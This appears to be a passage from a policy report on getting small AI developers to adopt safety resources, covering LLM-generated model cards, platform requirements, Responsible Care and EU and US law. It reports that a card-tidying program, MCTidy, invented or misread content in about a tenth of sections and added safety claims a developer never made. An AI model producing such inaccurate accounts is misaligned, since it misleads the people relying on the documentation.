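Automatic model card writing requires much less work from developers, but it worked badly at first. In *Unlocking Model Insights* (2023), several language models, including ChatGPT-3.5, performed poorly at filling in card entries for 25 models.

Results are much better now. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested a system called MCGenie on 48 popular models. They removed each model's card and gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files and the model's research paper, if it had one. They instructed Gemini to cite a source for every statement and to write "Insufficient information" where the files contained no answer.

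A panel of language models then checked the cards against the files and found no errors in 26 of the 48. In each of the others, it found one to three faulty sections out of about 34. Most errors were statements that didn't match the cited source, such as the wrong size for a dataset. The true error rate is uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the cards and was on the panel, and nobody confirmed the verdicts by hand.

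The sample was also favourable, because Toma and colleagues chose models whose original cards had at least 1,000 words and excluded fine-tunes. However, they also tested what happens without a research paper, which is probably closer to a hobbyist's situation. The table shows how often selected sections were empty. The last column covers the 26 models that had a paper, with the paper removed.

| Section | Developers' own cards | Generated from all files | Generated without the paper |
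| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the model is unsuitable for | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| Overall test results | 29% | 42% | 88% |
| Ethical considerations | 27% | 31% | 69% |
| Caveats | 6% | 25% | 54% |

In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps in a larger test, in which ten language models wrote cards for models and datasets from 2,541 research papers. The best one left out about 21% of the fields a full model card should contain, and giving it more source material hardly helped. On average, the ten language models filled in fewer than half of the ethics fields.

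Filling in more fields didn't guarantee a better card. Google's Gemma 3 filled in 73% of model-card fields, close to the leading model's 79%, but scored 3.94 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.55 for the leading model. Language models also wrote the reference cards, and people checked only a sample, so these scores partly measure how much the models agree with each other. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for a person to review.

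Newer language models would probably leave fewer gaps, but they can't supply the results of a test that nobody ran. Suppose the hobbyist runs a generator on "friendly support model, v2". The generator can work out the model's size from the files, and perhaps its parent model and licence, but not whether it now refuses fewer dangerous requests, because she never checked. A well-designed generator would leave that section blank, but a poorly designed one might copy the laboratory's results from the parent's card or add a stock warning about bias. An audit would then count her model as documented, and the salon company might trust results that no longer apply, whereas a blank page would at least have made clear that it had no information.

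Toma and colleagues saw a mild version of this with a second program, MCTidy, which was instructed to rearrange existing cards under standard headings and add nothing. It still invented or misread something in 10.2% of sections. In ten of the 48 cards, it pasted in the template's description of what an ethics section should contain. It also added broad claims about safety practices to the card for a DeepSeek model, and readers would naturally have taken them for DeepSeek's own.

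Automation can add information when the software measures something. Most of the environmental-impact sections in the 2022 audit came from tools that built the model and tracked its carbon emissions. The wording was standard, but developers got a measurement they would probably never have made themselves. A card generator could send a fixed set of harmful requests to a fine-tuned model and its parent model, then print both refusal rates. That would be more useful to the salon company than several pages of fluent text.

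### Templates, requirements and defaults

A model hub can reach every uploader by changing its own pages. The audits showed that templates mostly add stock text, and optional guidance also seems to do little to improve content. When Bhat and colleagues sampled 50 model cards from popular Hugging Face models in 2022, only one discussed ethics or bias, although the site offered instructions and training material.

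The reusers Ajibode and colleagues surveyed wanted a mandatory template. The best before-and-after evidence on requirements comes from code-sharing sites, several of which made two-factor login compulsory. Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Combs (2022), in *GitHub starts 2FA transition for all contributors*, reported that only 16.5% of active GitHub users had it in May 2022. The figure was 6.44% on npm, the main site for JavaScript packages.

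GitHub began to require two-factor login in March 2023, starting with the users whose accounts could do the most damage. According to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024), nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement that year enrolled. Support requests about two-factor login fell by a third, which GitHub credits to its preparation. GitHub also asked users to check their settings after 28 days, which led a quarter of them to fix a mistake or replace a lost login method.

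The 95% figure applies only to people GitHub selected. Among all active contributors, use of two-factor login rose by 54%. If the share was still about 16.5% when the requirement began, this increase would bring it to only about 25%.

Measured uptake depends heavily on which accounts are counted. PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024) reports that after the Python site PyPI introduced its own two-factor login requirement, about 80% of users who had logged in since January 2024 had enrolled. The rest could do nothing on the site until they did. The enrolled users, about 140,000 people, made up only about 16% of all accounts, many of which were presumably abandoned.

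*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared sites with different rules on digital signatures, which let users check who published a file. This is closer to the problem with model cards, because a signature can be present but worthless. In 2023, developers signed 97.1% of files on Maven Central, a site for Java packages where signing was compulsory. On the three sites where it was optional, they signed 1.0% or less, with Hugging Face lowest at 0.1%.

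However, only 72.9% of Maven's signatures were valid. Most of the others failed because the keys needed to check them had expired, were missing or were faulty. Docker Hub, which hosts packaged software, has a signing tool that checks each signature as the developer makes it. All of its signatures were valid, but developers signed only 1.0% of uploads. Compulsory signing seems to have produced many signatures on Maven, while Docker Hub's signatures seem to have been valid because of the built-in check.

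Smaller changes to a site also made a difference. Signing on PyPI fell after the site removed features in 2018 that had encouraged it. On Docker Hub, signing rose after a 2019 redesign showed users more about where software came from. Widely reported attacks had no discernible effect, even the SolarWinds attack of 2020, one of the largest through a software supplier. These comparisons aren't randomised, so something else may have caused the changes, but they suggest that changing a website affects signing more than publicity about attacks does.

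The evidence on two-factor login applies only partly to model cards. Two-factor login takes a few minutes to set up, and software can check that it works. A risk section takes longer, developers have to write a new one for each model, and a website can't easily tell a careful one from boilerplate. If risk sections were compulsory, many developers would probably write something like "none known". Requirements should work better for things that software can verify, such as a tag naming the parent model, an attached licence or a results file from a standard test.

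A hub could also limit a requirement to widely used models. According to GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2022), as of late 2022 npm required two-factor login from maintainers of packages with over a million weekly downloads or over 500 dependent packages. A similar rule for models would exempt students uploading coursework. It would need a much lower threshold to cover the fine-tunes behind most of IBM's Granite family, which together had only 128 descendants.

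Developers on Hugging Face can also use access requests, which require users to accept terms before downloading a model. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* found such controls on only 0.9% of models at the end of 2023. An access request would show a usage policy to everyone who downloads the original model, unlike Alibaba's separate web page. Users could still accept the terms without reading them, and a fine-tuned copy may have no such control.

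Defaults require the least effort from developers. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026) describes how npm used to run scripts automatically when a programmer installed a package, which attackers could exploit. Since version 12, programmers have had to turn this feature on. The paper predicts that the change will reduce the risk but doesn't measure the effect.

A company that hosts AI models could likewise turn on a safety classifier for every customer and let them switch it off. The salon company would then have a filter even if it didn't know what a classifier was. The host would need to let customers adjust individual categories. Otherwise some, such as the start-up with the symptom checker, might turn off the whole filter.

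### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Cost to the developer | Stage of uptake reached | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone else writes the card | Almost none | Nominal presence, with some substance if the facts are already public | Weak: 42 models, with conflicting results from two batches |
| Prompts while writing | Learning the tool and writing the card | Substantive use, during one session | Very weak: 16 people for about an hour |
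| Automatic card writing | A few minutes, plus time to check the draft | Nominal presence, with some substance if good sources exist | Moderate on accuracy, none on whether developers use or check the cards |
| Platform requirements and defaults | Minutes for two-factor login, longer for a card, almost nothing for a default | Substantive use of two-factor login, mostly nominal presence for cards | Strong for login requirements, indirect for AI safety resources |

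Platform changes look the most promising, mainly because they reach people who would never install a documentation tool. But none of these studies randomly varied a model hub's upload form and then had people read the resulting cards. Hugging Face could run this trial by asking a random half of uploaders whether they tested the model after training it and what they found. If 2% of cards normally contain something specific about risks, a trial with about 1,140 uploaders in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%. The site gained more than 600,000 models in under a year, so recruiting that many uploaders should take days or weeks.

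A trial of defaults could also measure harm. A hosting company would turn on a classifier for a random half of its new customers, then record how many left it on, how many harmful replies got through and how many harmless messages it blocked. The sample would need enough small companies to report their results separately, since small companies are the least likely to change a setting they have never heard of.

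## Whether low uptake undermines voluntary governance

Voluntary governance relies on norms, guidance and tools that nobody is legally bound to follow. The low uptake among small developers is the starting point for an argument against it:

1. Suppliers cannot control open-weight models after releasing them.
2. Safety then depends on whether downstream developers use the published resources.
3. Most of them do not.
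4. Nothing else fills the gap.
5. Voluntary governance therefore fails where people need it most.

Uptake data alone does not establish that low uptake undermines voluntary governance, because it covers what developers do but not where harm occurs. If the developers who skip the resources mostly make low-stakes products such as homework projects and haircut chatbots, voluntary governance could fail very often without hurting many people.

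### Control before and after release

Chae and colleagues are right that suppliers of open-weight models cannot recall released weights and often have no practical way to monitor, detect or correct what happens downstream.

The concern that low uptake undermines voluntary governance applies to a minority of AI use. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which closed models, whose suppliers don't release the weights, account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. The 80% is a rough figure because reliable usage data are scarce. Suppliers of closed models can filter messages and suspend accounts. Some of the remaining 20% runs on the servers of hosting companies, which could also add filters.

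Suppliers of open-weight models still decide what to publish and on what terms. Among the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, those that require users to accept conditions first accounted for about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. Models with a usage policy in their licence fell from 14.5% of downloads in 2023 to 9.7% in 2025. Models with openly available training data fell from 79.3% in the period up to 2022 to 39.8%. Suppliers therefore neglect voluntary measures too, and small developers can't pass on information that suppliers never published.

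### How concentrated use is

Most small developers probably don't use the resources, since at most about a third of the models with some real use have cards that include anything specific about risks. But small developers account for a smaller share of use than of models. Longpre and colleagues listed the 200 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in each week from June 2020 to August 2025. The same models often recurred, so the lists contained only 2,875 distinct models, or about 0.15% of those on the site. These received 49.6% of all downloads.

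Another 48% of downloads is spread across about 848,000 models, an average of roughly 1,000 each over five years. Developers outside the top 20 also increased their share of downloads from 20% to more than 50%, even when Longpre and colleagues credited downloads of adapted models to the original developer. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Qwen gained users.

Three organisations that repackage other people's models, for example to run on ordinary computers, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. If they kept the original model cards and policies attached, that information would reach many people who never visit the original developer's page.

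Many popular models also can't cause the harms that most worry safety researchers. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, although a few very large models raised the average to 20.8 billion. Text generators made up 20.3% of downloads among the most popular models, and image generators 23.0%. Many of the others sort text into categories or turn it into numbers for a search engine, so they can be biased but can't generate scam messages or false dosages.

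These figures weaken the claim that low uptake leaves most AI use unprotected. But they don't show where harm occurs, because the start-up with the symptom checker might download a model once and use it to serve 100,000 patients.

### Which deployments cause the harm

The effect of a safety resource depends on who adopts it and how well it works for them:

Harm prevented = Σ aᵢhᵢeᵢ

Here aᵢ is 1 if product i uses the resource and 0 if it doesn't, hᵢ is the harm the product would cause without the resource, and eᵢ is the share of that harm the resource prevents.

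Suppose there are 1,000 products. Without the resource, 950 would cause one unit of harm each and 50 would cause 100 units each, for a total of 5,950. The resource halves the harm from each product it is used on, and it is used on 100 products, so uptake is 10%. If those 100 include all 50 high-harm products, the resource prevents 2,525 units, or 42% of the total. If they include none of them, it prevents 50 units, or less than 1%.

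None of the audits or surveys compared uptake with how dangerous the products were, so it isn't clear which case is closer to reality. Well-meaning developers of risky products have more reason to take care, because a mistake could ruin them. That doesn't apply to people who intend harm, such as fraudsters, who won't install a classifier that blocks their own scam messages.

The best open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones by only months, and fine-tuning can weaken the open models' safety training, although tests of published fine-tunes gave mixed results. A small number of people could therefore do serious damage with a downloaded model, and they would ignore a model card or testing guide even if every honest developer used one. Deliberate misuse is a reason not to rely on voluntary downstream measures at all, however many developers adopt them.

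Low uptake matters for accidents, such as a chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice because nobody tested it. But higher uptake prevents accidents only if the resource works. If developers fill in a risk section with stock text, eᵢ is zero, and even 100% uptake would prevent no accidents.

### Evidence from the chemical industry

Older industries offer better evidence on whether voluntary programmes change behaviour. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created one of the best known, Responsible Care, in 1989. The Bhopal disaster had damaged the whole industry's reputation, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. All members of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified which procedures companies must have but not how far they must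 cut pollution. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the association didn't expel any for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other chemical companies. They used a government register in which US factories must report their toxic emissions. The data covered 3,606 factories, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and calculated what a factory of a given size and type would normally emit. In simplified form, each factory's score was:

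Relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

King and Lenox then found that members' scores improved more slowly than non-members' scores. The gap was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for fixed differences between companies, so they are cautious about saying the programme did harm. But they found no sign that it helped members cut their emissions. Without the comparison group, the programme would have looked successful, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

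By 1996 the programme's 160 members made up only about one in ten companies but owned about a third of the factories. Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, probably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the costs of failed self-regulation often fall on the whole industry, not just on the company responsible. A hobbyist developer with an anonymous account has even less reason than a small chemical company to protect everyone else's reputation.

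Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join too. King and Lenox suggest that membership can make poor performers look like everyone else. A completed model card could similarly make an untested model look like a tested one.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a programme run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and backed by a government regulator. The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King argues that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that they need impartial checks, often by third parties.

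Outside checks alone may not be enough to make a voluntary programme effective. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. This is likely because an auditor can confirm that a plant has the required procedures even if the plant pollutes as much as before.

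The programme may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that members' plants had fewer accidents than comparable plants but polluted more. This would make sense, since an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If the same holds for AI, voluntary measures should work best when the deployer is harmed by its own mistakes. The salon company would lose customers if its chatbot revealed their appointments, whereas the hobbyist would lose nothing if a stranger used her model for fraud.

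Responsible Care is an imperfect guide to small AI developers, because its members were manufacturers that had at least promised to follow its codes. It shows what can happen when companies adopt a programme without sanctions, which is more like publishing an empty model card than publishing none. It is therefore better evidence that raising uptake without checking results is risky than that low uptake is the problem. An empty programme would also be harder to expose in AI. King and Lenox could measure emissions only because the law made factories report them, and developers of ordinary chatbots have no similar duty to report harm.

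### What the law requires by size

The main laws on advanced models deliberately leave out small developers. Chae and colleagues note that the duty to disclose safety risks applies mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) under the EU's AI Act, and more than 10²⁶ under California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

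The EU has lighter rules for smaller general-purpose models. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies such a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

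Few fine-tuners will come anywhere near that. A standard estimate is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

If the hobbyist fine-tunes a three-billion-parameter model on 5,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, in three passes, she uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Even for the smallest model that counts as general-purpose, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²² operations, roughly 250,000 times as many. The rule spares people like her a lot of paperwork. But the amount of compute used doesn't show how much the training changed the model's behaviour, and training on fewer than 100 examples can undo safeguards.

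The rules for finished products depend more on what the products do. The AI Act treats some uses as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring, and will require companies to document and test systems for these uses. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Deployers of these systems will also have duties, such as following the provider's instructions and having a competent person oversee the system.

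A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. These duties amount to a compulsory model card plus technical help. However, the original provider can avoid them by clearly stating that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and cautious providers will probably do so.

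Under the EU AI Act, small companies get a simpler documentation form, quality-control duties scaled to their size, and lower maximum fines. Amendments to the Act extended much of this relief to companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover. The law firm White & Case cautions in its summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, that the simpler route leaves many of the substantive requirements in place.

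The amendments also come close to making some safety resources compulsory. From 2 December 2026, companies may not put an AI system on the EU market if it is designed to make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The preamble to the amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists refusal training, content classifiers, filters and usage restrictions as possible safeguards. Small companies are not exempt, but the safeguards expected depend on what is reasonable for the particular system, including one released as open source.

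The table shows how these laws apply to different kinds of developers and deployers. Anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market is also subject to the ban on sexual deepfakes.

| Developer or deployer | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hobbyist who republishes a lightly fine-tuned model | Usually no duties as a model provider | Not covered |
| Salon company with a booking chatbot | Make clear that customers are talking to AI; support staff's understanding of AI | Not covered |
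| Start-up that screens job applicants | The same, plus high-risk duties from December 2027 | Not covered |
| Start-up with a symptom checker | The same as the salon company, plus high-risk duties from August 2028 if the product is a medical device that needs outside assessment | Not covered |
| Laboratory with a model above 10²⁶ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Covered by SB 53, and by the RAISE Act if revenue exceeds $500 million |

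### Who has only voluntary measures

People who fine-tune and republish models are the clearest case. These laws don't require the hobbyist to write a model card, test her model or tell anyone that it refuses fewer requests than the original. Deployers of ordinary chatbots are in a similar position. The salon company's main duties under the AI Act concern disclosure and staff knowledge, and neither requires it to test its chatbot. Start-ups with high-risk products will have to meet the Act's testing requirements later, but for now they can launch without doing so.

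The public has other protections. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI. The AI Act leaves the EU's data-protection law in force, so a chatbot that reveals clients' appointments could already put the salon company in breach of that law. Medical devices have their own rules. Hosted models come with some safeguards, and many businesses have a person check the AI's output before using it.

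But much of this protection works only after something has gone wrong, or depends on a person reading each answer. It doesn't reliably make a small company test a customer-facing chatbot before launch. So the argument against voluntary governance is strongest for products that answer the public directly, could hurt someone through an unintended error, and either fall outside the high-risk categories or launch before the high-risk rules apply.

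### Ways to close the gap

Legislators could place more duties on deployers, who are best placed to test the finished product. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes shows how to do this narrowly, by naming a harm and letting companies choose their safeguards. The main objection is cost. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) cites European Commission impact assessments that put the cost of compliance for one high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros. ACT lobbies for small technology companies and has an interest in quoting high figures, but even a tenth of that would hurt a five-person company. A week of testing would cost far less, so the expense depends largely on whether the law requires a test or a full assessment with paperwork.

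Complex rules also raise compliance costs. ACT advises companies to sort their AI products into five groups because each group now has its own deadlines. It had asked for practical tools and templates, and complains that it mostly got changes to the legal text. Small companies already ignore many free templates, but they might use an official one if completing it fulfilled a legal duty.

Duties on model hubs would affect far fewer organisations. Chae and colleagues want baseline disclosure regardless of a model's popularity. They propose a standard safety card that lists which models a new one is derived from, where its safety training came from and how it behaved in tests. A rule would work best where software can check the result, as with login requirements on code-sharing sites. Limiting the rule to widely used models and large repackagers would exempt students. It would still give a few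 private companies more power over what people may publish, and some developers would move to sites with looser rules.

Safer defaults would require the least work from small developers. Hosts could switch on classifiers by default, and laboratories could remove dangerous material from their training data before releasing a model. Defaults work best on hosted services because people can alter a model they download. Defaults would also apply one company's idea of harm to everyone downstream, unless customers could adjust them.

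Buyers and insurers could supply the outside pressure that King and Lenox think self-regulation needs. A chain of salons could refuse to buy a chatbot without seeing test results, and an insurer could charge more to cover an untested one. Testing might still delay a small supplier's launch, but it would also help the supplier win business. Small buyers are unlikely to start this, because few formally review even their suppliers' computer security. Hospitals and public bodies are better placed to start it. Insurers would need loss data, which are scarce. Buyers and insurers might also settle for certificates, but the results of certification in the chemical industry are a reason to ask for test results instead.

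Governments could also choose not to impose duties on small developers. Most uploads have almost no users, and fixed compliance costs burden the smallest companies most. The EU softened its rule on staff training partly because the stricter version particularly burdened smaller companies. Openness has also reduced the largest suppliers' share of the market. Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40% to 60% of Hugging Face downloads before late 2022, but Longpre and colleagues describe their position by 2025 as marginal. Independent developers took much of that share, and heavy duties could return some of it to companies that have legal departments to handle compliance.

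This is a good argument for sparing hobbyists and students. It is a much weaker argument for sparing a company whose product could injure people, because those people never agreed to take the risk for the sake of competition. The number of employees is a poor guide to that risk, since a symptom checker run by five people can serve more people than a hospital.
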